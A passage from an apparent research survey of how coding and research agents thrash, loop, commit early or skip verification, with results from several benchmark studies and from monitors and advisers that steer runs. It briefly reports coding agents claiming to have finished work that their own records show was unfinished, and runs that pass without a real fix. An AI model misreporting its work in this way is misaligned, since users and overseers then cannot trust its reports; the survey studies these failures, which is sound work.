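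In the paper's example of reversion, DeepSeek-V3 changed a file at step 14, ran tests that failed at steps 15 and 16, and restored the file at step 17. This is reasonable behaviour, so a higher rate of reversion in failed runs may only mean that the agents made more bad edits in those runs.

Shu and colleagues looked for a narrower pattern in newer models, in which an agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again at least twice, and each edit either fails or is later overwritten. This happened in 5.0% of resolved runs and 8.8% of failed runs on SWE-bench Verified. By their counts, about 60% of the runs with this pattern still succeeded. The pattern was four times as common on the hardest tasks as on the easiest (13.8% against 3.4%). On SWE-Bench Pro, it was more common in resolved runs than in failed ones.

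They also compared failed runs with successful runs at the same task. Depending on the pair of agents, 15% to 44% of the failed runs had less stable edits than the successful run, with more rewriting or repeated failures. But in a wider set of comparisons between Claude Code and OpenCode, both with Opus 4.6, the figure was 13.2%, compared with 15.4% for failed runs. For GPT-5.4 in Codex and OpenCode, it was 31.4%, compared with 37.6%. When the task is the same, unstable editing seems to be only slightly more common in failed runs.

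The scaffold also affects how much work an agent loses. With GPT-5.4, 10% of actions in a typical Codex run failed or were later overwritten by the agent, compared with 20% in a typical OpenCode run.

A more informative way to study discarded work is to test every version of the code the agent saves, which shows whether each change helped, did harm or made no difference. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) did this in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* for 2,000 runs in which five models solved programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, a less widely used language. A language model then labelled the work between consecutive versions, and the researchers reviewed its labels.

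Google's Gemma 4, a fairly small model, ended 24% of these stretches of work in OCaml by returning to an earlier version. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did so in any of the four languages. On one problem, Gemma alternated between two broken versions for seven turns, reproducing them exactly. Thrashing turns into looping at this point, because the agent keeps changing its work but has run out of new things to try.

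Gemma kept the same algorithm throughout that problem but couldn't write it in valid OCaml. When it finally identified the specific error, the unchanged algorithm passed every test. A firmer commitment would not have helped, because Gemma was already committed to a correct approach. Across all its OCaml runs, 92% of the failing versions didn't compile. Wu and colleagues found that in 60% of the cases where Gemma went from being stuck to a full solution in OCaml, it did so by fixing a specific bug it had identified.

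In its Python runs, by contrast, Gemma rewrote a working solution and left it working 258 times, often to tidy the code or make it faster. It went directly from first passing all the tests to failing all of them only once. In that run, it had flagged its solution as possibly too slow, and it ended by submitting broken code. These problems are small and the agents could see all the tests, so mistakes may be harder to notice in a large project.

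### How many failures thrashing could explain

Here are Kim and colleagues' categories as shares of both the edit-quality failures and all the failures they analysed with SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified.

| Category | Runs | Share of 914 edit-quality failures | Share of all 1,607 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused thrashing | 266 | 29.1% | 16.6% |
| Near-correct edit spoiled | 97 | 10.6% | 6.0% |
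| Wrong logic | 302 | 33.0% | 18.8% |
| Wrong function in the right file | 161 | 17.6% | 10.0% |
| Incomplete repair | 72 | 7.9% | 4.5% |
| No edit to the right file | 16 | 1.8% | 1.0% |

The remaining 43% of failures came at an earlier stage. The smaller categories are approximate, because all 914 runs by definition included edits to at least half of the right functions, and so the labels "wrong function" and "no edit" can't be literally true of all of them.

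Unless the rule missed many cases, thrashing in the strict sense therefore explains at most about one in six of these failures. The true share is probably lower, since some of the 266 runs were ordinary attempts to carry out a wrong idea. The 1,607 runs leave out about 330 failed runs, mostly by Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, in which the agent stopped before producing anything TrajEval could read. If none of those involved thrashing, the share falls to 14%.

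Adding the spoiled edits raises the total to 22.6%, and the loosest thresholds that Kim and colleagues tried would raise it to about 32%. In five runs, or 0.3% of the failures, an agent demonstrably had a correct repair and lost it. On PolyBench Verified, where more agents failed to find the right code, the two forms together account for at most about 8% of failures.

The share of failures due to coherence collapse varies less between models than one might expect. On SWE-bench Verified, it is 18% for Qwen3-32B, 23% for GPT-5 and 29% for Qwen3-Coder-480B, the highest of the seven models. None of the models failed mainly in this way.

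## Verification, and runs that pass without good order

In five of the failed runs that Kim and colleagues studied, the agent made a correct repair but later lost it. If it had tested the repair and trusted the result, it would have had a reason to stop. To verify a repair, an agent has to run a test that could reveal a mistake, read the result correctly, and act on it.

### Running, reading and acting

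In an SWE-agent run that Liu and colleagues describe, DeepSeek-V3 worked on the bug sympy-19783. It edited the code and reran the script it had written to reproduce the bug. The output showed the bug was still there, so the model changed its fix and eventually solved the task.

Results can be hard to read because many of the tests that agents write don't raise an error when the program is wrong. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined test files that five models from late 2025 wrote while working on SWE-bench Verified. Statements that print a value far outnumbered assertions, which compare a value with the expected one and raise an error if they differ. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and 5 assertions per resolved task. In the invented run with the export function, an assertion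 would have failed, but a script that prints "200" finishes normally, and the agent has to notice that the file should have 250 rows. Some of the printing is probably exploration, though, since it also shows an agent how the program behaves.

Agents sometimes get the right result but report something else. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found that the coding agents claimed to have finished when their own records showed they had not.

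When a test passes, the agent should act on the result by stopping. Sahoo and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-4.1 had a one-line Django fix in place by step 6, and the tests passed at step 43. It then kept reading the same directories for 57 more steps. The run counts as resolved, but it used 2.6 million tokens.

### When the test shares the mistake

The hardest case is when an agent misunderstands what the program should do, then writes both a repair and a test based on that misunderstanding. The test passes, the agent reads the result correctly, and it submits the wrong repair without anything in the trajectory looking out of order.

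*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in Java. The faulty code compares a piece of text with the same text stored in a different type of object, and Java treats the two as unequal. A model's test written from this code asserted that the comparison should be false, so the test passes because of the bug. A test written from the correct code asserted that the comparison should be true.

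Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much it matters whether a model writes tests before or after code. They had five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solve short programming tasks, and kept the faulty solutions. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

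Writing the tests first nearly doubled the detection rate, but those tests still missed three-quarters of the faults. The researchers had deliberately kept faults that were hard to detect, so both detection rates would be higher on typical mistakes. A model may also misread a task the same way twice, even if it doesn't see its earlier code the second time.

Stronger models have trouble writing good tests too. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents with six recent frontier models write tests from a description of a program, then ran the tests on copies of the program with planted faults. The best agent's tests caught 55% of the faults, and four of the six agents caught fewer than 40%. The agents mostly understood the descriptions, since 88% of their tests were valid and the programs they wrote themselves passed up to 93% of the reference tests. But they wrote too few tests and missed the combinations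 of inputs that would have exposed the faults.

*ExecCritic* (2026) gave repair agents tests that a separate agent had written. Strong tests improved the repairs, but weak ones could make them worse than having no tests.

A count of test runs measures how often an agent checked its work, but not whether those checks could have found the mistake. In the twelve cases where no agent found the short repair, the agents made wrong repairs that passed their own tests.

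### How runs end

In the 4,000 runs that Liu and colleagues labelled, resolved runs almost always end in validation. Unresolved runs often end in localization or patching, which could mean the agent never got as far as checking its work.

Some of this difference comes from how the runs stopped. SWE-agent ended a run when it had cost $2, and OpenHands ended one after 100 iterations, so a run that reached its limit ended in whatever phase the agent was in. Devstral-Small was still patching, after 183 failed text replacements, when it reached the $2 limit. Many of DeepSeek-R1's runs also stopped early because the model answered in the wrong format.

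The labels and the instructions also contribute. Graphectory counts a final reread of edited source code as localization, and both scaffolds tell the agent to test after editing.

Some successful runs skip validation. DeepSeek-V3 resolved django-13820 with SWE-agent by viewing a few files, making one edit and submitting it untested, as it did on django-10973. With OpenHands, the same model also resolved django-13820, but ran tests before and after its edit.

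Agents also test before the end of a run. In the resolved runs with test files that Chen and colleagues examined, agents wrote the first test file 41% of the way through on average and the last at 78%.

### Whether more testing goes with success

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 19 agents and found that those that spent a larger share of their steps on validation tended to solve more tasks, with a rank correlation of +0.50. The share ranged from 0.1% to 39.3%. Claude Opus 4.5 in the Sonar scaffold had the highest share and solved 79% of the tasks, while GPT-4 in SWE-agent spent 13% of its steps on validation and solved 23%.

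ByteDance's Doubao model in the scaffold Trae had the lowest share, solving 78% of the tasks with almost no detected validation. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that the model writes correct repairs without needing to test them. The scaffold may instead have tested repairs in a way their rules didn't detect.

The correlation compares agents of very different strength, so it has the same weakness as the correlation between late first edits and success. Within a single model, the relationship reverses. All five models that regularly wrote test files in Chen and colleagues' data ran them more often in failed runs than in resolved ones. They averaged 6.5 executions per failed run and 4.8 per resolved run, probably because an agent on a hard task keeps getting bad results and trying again. Run length showed the same kind of reversal.

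An experiment by Chen and colleagues is more informative. GPT-5.2 normally wrote test files on only 2.4% of the 500 tasks and solved 359 (71.8%). When they told it to write test files, it did so on another 93% of the tasks and again solved 359. It solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. They also told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2, which usually wrote test files, not to write them. These models solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance.

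On this benchmark, writing new test files makes little difference to the number of tasks solved. The agents could still run the project's existing tests or check something with a single command, so the experiment doesn't show that verification is useless. The results are also consistent with a real loss of up to about six percentage points.

Ma and colleagues tested the simpler rule that an agent should run at least one test after changing the code. They could check it in 86 of their 126 configurations of model and scaffold. Runs that followed the rule succeeded more often in 50 configurations and less often in 33. The average effect was +0.017 on a scale from −1 to +1. For an agent that solves half its tasks and tests after a change in half its runs, that would be a 1.7-percentage-point difference in solve rate.

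The direction seems to depend more on the model than on the scaffold, since only the model's family explained the disagreement better than chance. Task difficulty could also produce the split. If a model tests only when it is unsure, its tested runs will include more of the hard tasks, and testing will appear harmful. The rule also counts a run as tested even if the test failed and the agent submitted anyway. Ma and colleagues add that agents may have tested less because they could see the grading tests, but according to OpenAI's description of the benchmark, the agent never sees them.

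### How AgentLens scores a run

The studies discussed so far each looked at one part of the process. AgentLens, built by Sahoo and colleagues, scores a whole run by comparing it with successful runs at the same task. It first merges five successful runs into a reference graph, where runs that begin with equivalent steps share a path until they diverge. Steps can be equivalent without being identical, for example when two agents read overlapping parts of the same file. AgentLens never scores a run against a graph that includes that run.

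AgentLens then calculates four measures, each from 0 to 100. The table gives each measure's weight in the full score and how well that measure alone separates passing from failing runs.

| Measure | What it rewards | Weight | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (*A*) | Matching one path through the graph, in roughly the same order | 0.20 | 0.710 |
| Coverage (*C*) | Matching many of the graph's steps, in any order | 0.15 | 0.718 |
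| Order (*K*) | Moving forward through the phases without backtracks or blind retries | 0.30 | 0.728 |
| Timing (*T*) | Having a similar mix of activities in the early, middle and late thirds of the run | 0.35 | 0.653 |

The full score is the weighted sum:

$$f = 0.20A + 0.15C + 0.30K + 0.35T$$

An agent that takes an unusual but orderly route, with *A* = 40, *C* = 35, *K* = 90 and *T* = 85, would score 70. An agent that takes most of the usual steps in a muddled order, with *A* = 75, *C* = 80, *K* = 30 and *T* = 40, would score 50. Order and timing account for 65% of the weight because that weighting best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot set of 278.

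Sahoo and colleagues sort the passing runs into tiers using a second score, which has similar components and gives every passing run 10 points for passing. Runs with at least 70 points are Ideal, those with at least 47 but under 70 are Solid, and those below 47 are Lucky Passes. Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) were Solid and 122 (10.7%) were Lucky Passes.

These percentages depend on somewhat arbitrary cut-offs. Sahoo and colleagues chose the upper one, 70, by convention. For the lower one, they took the value that best separated passes from failures on the first score, then applied it to the second.

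### Five types of Lucky Pass

Sahoo and colleagues divide the 122 Lucky Passes into five types:

| Type | What the agent did | Runs | Average steps | Runs with no verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | Made a quick edit and submitted it | 19 (15.6%) | 3.2 | 100% |
| Brute-force convergence | Kept trying until something worked | 42 (34.4%) | 35.6 | 40% |
| Incomplete implementation | Made a partial repair that the tests accepted | 41 (33.6%) | 12.1 | 44% |
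| Excessive exploration | Read widely and without focus | 5 (4.1%) | 50.4 | 20% |
| Divergent but valid | Solved the problem in an unusual way | 15 (12.3%) | 15.5 | 13% |

Brute-force convergence is looping or thrashing that ends in success, and it makes up only 3.7% of all passing runs. Sahoo and colleagues report missing verification as a fault in 94.3% of Lucky Passes, but by their counts only 57 of the 122 contain no verification at all. The higher figure must include runs that verified less than the reference runs did.

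The divergent runs hardly belong among the Lucky Passes. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it and tested the fix, but the run scored only 37 because few of its steps matched the graph. Without the divergent runs, the share of Lucky Passes falls to 9.4%.

Some of the other runs may not be real successes. The task with the most Lucky Passes (16) is requests-1724, a bug in a Python library for web requests. In one of these runs, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the library. In another, GPT-4.1 took 34 steps without editing anything. Neither run should have passed, because some of the grading tests are supposed to fail until the agent fixes the bug. Either AgentLens missed the edits or the tests can pass without a fix.

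The types vary by model. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal and unverified passes, GPT-4.1 produced all five with excessive exploration, and the two Codex models produced most of the incomplete implementations.

### Whether good order matters

The Lucky Passes show that an agent can succeed without orderly phases, even if some of these runs are mislabelled. The Ideal runs aren't especially orderly either. Cyclic patterns, in which the agent repeats a series of actions, appeared in 41.5% of Ideal runs and 15.6% of Lucky ones, partly because Ideal runs are longer.

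Good order also doesn't guarantee success. The full score separates passing from failing runs only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.766. A simpler method, which measures how closely a run resembles the most similar successful run, scored slightly higher, at 0.805.

The averages for each model are more revealing. This table uses the second score, without the 10 points for passing.

| Model | Pass rate | Lucky share of passes | Passing runs' score | Failing runs' score |
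|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 0.5% | 56.2 | 55.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 1.0% | 57.4 | 57.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 18.7% | 46.7 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 19.4% | 46.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 23.2% | 44.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 15.3% | 48.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7.6% | 49.2 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 4.1% | 53.4 | 47.1 |

For the two models with the highest pass rates, failed runs scored about as well as successful ones. GPT-4o's failures scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6's successes. The score seems to reflect each model's style of working as well as whether a run is going wrong.

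A more basic objection is that AgentLens can't independently show that order matters, because it gives higher scores to the order its designers expected. The reference graphs come only from successful runs, and the researchers chose the weights to separate passes from failures. A high score therefore means that a run resembles a typical success, so we should expect high-scoring runs to pass more often. The link between score and success may also arise because easier tasks allow a more direct route. Sahoo and colleagues found no correlation between a task's difficulty and the average score of its passing runs, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out for failing runs.

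The name "Lucky Pass" also implies that the same model would often fail if it attempted the task again, which the score doesn't measure. Researchers could check this, because the collection has nearly five runs per model and task on average. One case suggests that some of these passes involve little luck. Opus 4.6 solved scikit-learn-12585 six times with a short, untested edit. It averaged about five attempts per task, so it probably solved this one nearly every time.

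## What happens when someone intervenes in a run

If orderly work helps agents succeed, making an agent work in a better order should help it solve more tasks. AgentLens can't test this because it only scores finished runs. An experimenter can test it by changing some runs, leaving others alone and comparing the results. If both groups of runs use the same tasks, task difficulty can't explain a difference in results.

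### What a fair comparison needs

To test whether a message helps an agent solve tasks it has failed, the experimenter has to rerun those tasks both with and without the message, and count successes the same way in both conditions. For example, if an agent solves each of 100 tasks half the time, it will fail about 50 on the first attempt and solve about 25 of those on the second, even if the message is useless.

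Any message can also disrupt a run, so a trial needs a neutral message of equal length to show how much of the effect comes from the interruption. The message shouldn't come from a stronger model, because that model may pass on the solution, and the agent's success then wouldn't show that it had been looping or had settled too early. Most of the trials below don't meet all these conditions, but Mehta and Datta's trial of a prompt to commit does.

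### A monitor for loops and skipped phases

Liu and colleagues turned their Graphectory labels into a live monitor for SWE-agent. At each step it looks for three kinds of trouble:

- **Repeated cycles.** The monitor deletes the latest step from the conversation and tells the agent to summarise what is failing and "choose one decisive next step".
- **Skipped phases,** such as submitting without validation. The monitor again deletes the step, names the missing phase and tells the agent to follow the intended workflow.
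- **Stagnation,** such as five steps of navigation without an edit. The monitor keeps the step but warns the agent that it may be stuck.

The stagnation rule is strict. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, made its first edit at step 9.4 on average, so the monitor would often have warned it.

The first runs contained 153 troubled cases. Liu and colleagues repeated each of these tasks three times without the monitor and kept the 86 in which the trouble returned at least twice. In the other 67, the trouble mostly went away without intervention. They then ran the 86 tasks with the monitor.

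| Model | Tasks | Solved | Average steps | Runs with repeated cycles | Runs that broke the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 2 → 6 | 38.1 → 26.6 | 100% → 5.9% | 52.9% → 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 2 → 5 | 41.4 → 28.3 | 100% → 0% | 73.9% → 17.4% |
| Devstral-Small | 46 | 5 → 8 | 99.5 → 39.6 | 100% → 8.9% | 37.0% → 8.9% |

Oscillation fell by more than 90 percentage points for every model, but part of the drop is due to the monitor's design. The monitor removes each blocked step from its own record as well as from the conversation, so blocked repetitions apparently aren't counted.

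The rise from 9 solved tasks to 19 is also weak evidence. Without the monitor, a task counted as solved only if every repeated run solved it. With the monitor, the percentages are consistent with a single run per task. A task that an agent solves half the time has a 50% chance of counting as solved with one run, but only 25% if two runs must both succeed and 12.5% if three must. This difference in counting could account for the whole improvement.

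### Fixed messages and stronger advisers

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, tested a successor, LivePlan, on whole benchmarks, which avoids the problem of selecting troubled runs. When one of its rules fires, LivePlan can query a stronger model for advice about the next step. The table shows the share of 264 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro that each agent solved.

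| Agent's model | No monitor | Fixed messages | Adviser every five steps | Adviser when a rule fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

The fixed messages come closest to testing whether interrupting loops and skipped phases helps, because they contain nothing about the bug. With them, agents solved about 4 to 15 more tasks, though this could be partly chance. Most of the improvement came from the adviser, which was GPT-5.2-Codex for the first two models and MiniMax-M3 for the third. Consulting it when a rule fired worked 2 to 5 percentage points better than consulting it every five steps, so timing may matter too.

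Bad advice can delay commitment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3 had the exact location of the bug on screen at step 10. The five-step adviser wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found the bug and told it to keep exploring. By the time the adviser suggested a repair, the agent had decided to stop.

Rules of this kind also miss many failures. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added LivePlan to mini-SWE-agent and tested it on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The agent failed 152 tasks, and no rule fired in 35 of those runs. Two experts read the 35 runs and found that the agent had chosen the wrong code to change, written faulty logic or repaired only part of the problem. It had worked in good order but committed to a wrong or incomplete repair. Without a monitor, the agent failed 155 tasks, so LivePlan hardly helped here if both tests used the same model, as seems likely.

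Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.2, a stronger model, review GPT-5-mini's runs and give advice at fixed intervals. Of the 155 tasks that GPT-5-mini had failed alone, it solved 24% with a review every 3 steps and 14% with one every 15 steps. Some of the 14% would probably have been solved on a second attempt without reviews. Of the 145 tasks it had solved alone, it still solved at least 88% at every interval. Their system, Cadence, reviews more often when a run is going badly and can discard a step before the agent carries it out. It raised the solve rate by 25.3 percentage points in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold and 15.7 in Moatless.

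### Breaking loops directly

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how a record of a failed action affects the chance that a model repeats it. Let $a$ be the failed action, $C$ the conversation before it, and $C'$ the conversation once the scaffold has added the action and its error message. With $\pi$ as the model's probability of writing the action, the benefit of the record is

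$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C')$$

$G$ was negative for all six models tested, which were very small (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). It should be positive, since an error message ought to make a model less likely to repeat the failed action. When the models had four actions to choose from, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The text of the failed action alone accounted for 83% of the effect, so the models were mostly copying that text. Replacing the action with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Telling the models not to repeat the action didn't help.

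Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it returned the model to the situation that had led to the mistake. But the models solved as many tasks as before, which is evidence against loops being the cause of their failures.

*DeLoop* and *Stop Going in Circles* tested other ways to stop loops. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a repeated tool call as a loop if it returns the same result. Penalising each such call during training reduced Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 15.0%. Also training the model on its own alternative actions reduced the rate further, to 6.1%. The loop rate doesn't measure how many more tasks the model solves.

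*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) measures how intervening affects success. A small model plays text-based games and hands over to a stronger model, GLM-5.3, when it has taken the same action three times in the same situation. Compared with random handovers that gave GLM-5.3 about as many actions, this raised the success rate by 25 percentage points on map-reading tasks and 11 points on cooking tasks. The difference was smaller in a simulated household. Loops are therefore a useful sign that an agent needs help. However, each random handover lasted only one action, so some of the gain may come from letting the stronger model continue longer.

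The loop penalty is an example of a process reward, which depends on how an agent works as well as on whether it succeeds. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes a more general process reward for software agents. The model compares several of its own attempts at a task, and the comparison adjusts the reward from the tests. Every passing run still earns more than every failing run, however well the agent worked. But the model may misjudge what good work is, and training would then reinforce the mistake.

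### Asking an agent to commit

Mehta and Datta tested commitment more directly, with the Llama-3.1-70B agent whose hidden states they had compared across runs. After the agent had taken three steps on a HotpotQA question, they told it to choose a reasoning strategy and follow it. The prompt ended: "Do not change strategies or start over; build on what you have learned." Other runs continued from the same point with a neutral message of equal length or with no message. They ran each of 100 questions ten times in each condition.

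| Message after step 3 | Variability in number of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral filler | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Commit to a strategy | 0.095 | 90.8% |

Behaviour varied 28% less with the commitment prompt than with the filler. Compared with no message, the reduction was 15% and not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Part of the 28% difference may be due to the filler disrupting the agent, although the filler's own effect wasn't significant either.

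The prompt didn't improve accuracy. Four questions that the agent consistently got wrong stayed wrong, and 88 of the 89 that it consistently got right stayed right. These questions left little room for improvement, so the prompt might help more on harder ones. But accuracy tended to fall slightly where the prompt reduced variability most, which suggests that the prompt can make an agent persist with a wrong answer.

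### Confirming the right location

Kim and colleagues tried a different kind of encouragement with GPT-5 in SWE-agent. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the reference patch changes, they sent it a message confirming that the file was relevant. This raised its solve rate on SWE-bench Verified by 4.6 percentage points. The gain is modest for information that no real user would have, which fits their finding that GPT-5's failures usually happen after it has reached the right code.

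They then replaced the reference patch with a signal that an agent could have in practice. The message appeared when GPT-5 opened a file that at least three of six other models had opened in their own runs. The solve rate rose from 66.0% to 69.0%, with 39 tasks gained and 24 lost. If the message had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time (*p* = 0.08).

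This result is suggestive at best. On average, only 52% of the files that three or more models had opened were in the reference patch, so some messages probably encouraged GPT-5 to edit the wrong file. The comparison also has no control run with a neutral message, and some gains and losses would occur in any rerun.

### Blocking and undoing early commitments

DeepRewind, the system that Abaskohi and colleagues built for research agents, tries to prevent premature commitments. It keeps a record of the agent's sources, claims and hypotheses, and which of them depend on which. Before the agent accepts a claim, GPT-4o predicts how the record would change. DeepRewind then calculates the risk:

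$$\text{risk} = \frac{\kappa + \lambda + \gamma}{3}\,(1 - c)$$

Here $\kappa$ is, as before, how far the commitment narrows the competing hypotheses, $\lambda$ is the share of the evidence that contradicts the claim, and $\gamma$ is the amount of later work that a reversal would affect. The last term, $c$, is the estimated chance that further research would expose a mistake. DeepRewind blocks the commitment if the risk is above 0.35.

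Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.58, $\lambda$ is 0.3 and $\gamma$ is 0.6, which average 0.49. The agent may commit if $c$ is 0.5, which makes the risk 0.25, but not if $c$ is 0.2, which makes it 0.39. An agent can therefore commit early when it is likely to discover its own mistake.

If strong evidence against a claim appears after a commitment to it, DeepRewind withdraws the claim and marks the plans and drafts that depend on it as out of date, but keeps findings with independent support. The table shows blocking and undoing separately, with GPT-4o as the research agent. Recall is the share of expected findings that appear in the final report, measured on two benchmarks of 100 tasks each.

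| Version | Recall, DRBench | Recall, LiveDRBench | Commitments later overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 16.2% | 13.8% | 31.7% |
| Predictions made but ignored | 16.5% | 14.1% | 30.9% |
| Undoing only | 17.8% | 15.4% | 31.2% |
| Blocking only | 19.0% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Both | 19.6% | 17.1% | 13.1% |

Blocking claims helped more than undoing them. Across four models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the full system raised recall by an average of 3.6 percentage points and precision by 3.1. Overturned commitments fell from 31.7% to 13.1%, but this result is less informative because the system blocks claims partly based on the same contrary evidence that this measure counts.

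GPT-4o made the predictions as well as acting as the agent, so the gain in that setup can't come from a stronger adviser. But Abaskohi and colleagues didn't check whether the predictions were accurate or compare the system with one that blocks the same number of commitments at random. Any delay might help an agent that otherwise stops searching too soon. Even with DeepRewind, the GPT-4o agent missed more than 80% of the expected findings.

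### Keeping a correct edit

The five lost repairs passed when Kim and colleagues resubmitted them, but this shows only that recovery was possible. They had found these edits by comparing them with the reference patch, so any failure would have been surprising.

An agent has no reference patch, so it would have to recognise a good edit while it works. Kim and colleagues suggest running tests after each edit and freezing the code when they pass. The simplest version they describe uses the benchmark's grading tests, which an agent never sees, and could require 10 to 40 times as many test runs. An agent that relied on its own tests might freeze a wrong repair, because the tests can be based on the same misunderstanding as the repair.

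One study of SWE-agent failures on SWE-bench Verified estimates that saving edits could rescue at most 30 of the 97 runs in which an agent spoiled a promising repair. That would be about 2% of all the failures analysed. The researchers haven't yet run agents with such a safeguard.

### Reconsidering compared with a better plan

*PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between committing and reconsidering. Its system stops an agent when it first tries to edit the source code, which happened a median of 60% of the way through the run in the study's sample. A separate model reads what the agent has found and writes one repair plan. The agent then continues with that plan but may depart from it.

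In one experiment, failed OpenHands runs were restored to a point just before their first source-code edit and continued in different ways. Each time, the agent kept its earlier findings and remaining budget. The table shows how many of these runs succeeded.

| How the run continued | Qwen3-Coder-30B (223 runs) | Devstral-Small (174 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| Told to reconsider its reasoning | 5.8% | 9.8% |
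| Plan from the agent's own model | 5.4% | 11.5% |
| Plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| Plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.4% | 30.5% |

These agents mostly seem to have lacked a correct idea for the repair, which GPT-5.6 Sol could supply. Neither a prompt to reconsider nor a plan from the same model helped much more than continuing. The prompt should have helped more if the agents had only needed to doubt their first idea, and the plan should have helped more if they had failed mainly because they hadn't settled on one.

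Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans may contain remembered solutions as well as good reasoning. The model solves 96.2% of SWE-bench Verified on its own, and OpenAI's audit found that leading models could recall some of the original repairs.

A comparison of live runs also suggests that the choice of adviser matters more than the timing of its advice. PAUSE intervenes whether or not the agent seems to be in trouble, LivePlan intervenes only after a loop, a skipped phase or stagnation, and a system named SICA reviews runs regularly. With Qwen3-Coder-30B in SWE-agent and GPT-5.6 Sol as adviser, the solve rate rose from 50.2% to 65.0% with PAUSE, 61.8% with LivePlan and 67.6% with SICA. PAUSE didn't differ significantly from either of the others, though SICA's advice cost almost nine times as much.

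Plans can also damage runs that were going well. Patel and colleagues restored 178 runs that had originally succeeded. Ten failed when they continued without a message, ten failed with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26 failed with plans from the weaker Qwen3-30B-Thinking. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a study of 16,991 trajectories that similarly found that suitable plans helped but poor ones were worse than none.

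Giving a coding agent a better idea for the repair helps much more than telling it to commit or reconsider. Saving good edits could rescue only a few runs. Delaying commitments has helped research agents, perhaps because an agent that can't yet accept a claim keeps searching and finds new evidence, whereas a coding agent that rereads its own reasoning may find nothing new. The largest gains in coding also depend on an adviser stronger than the agent, and the strongest models have no such adviser.
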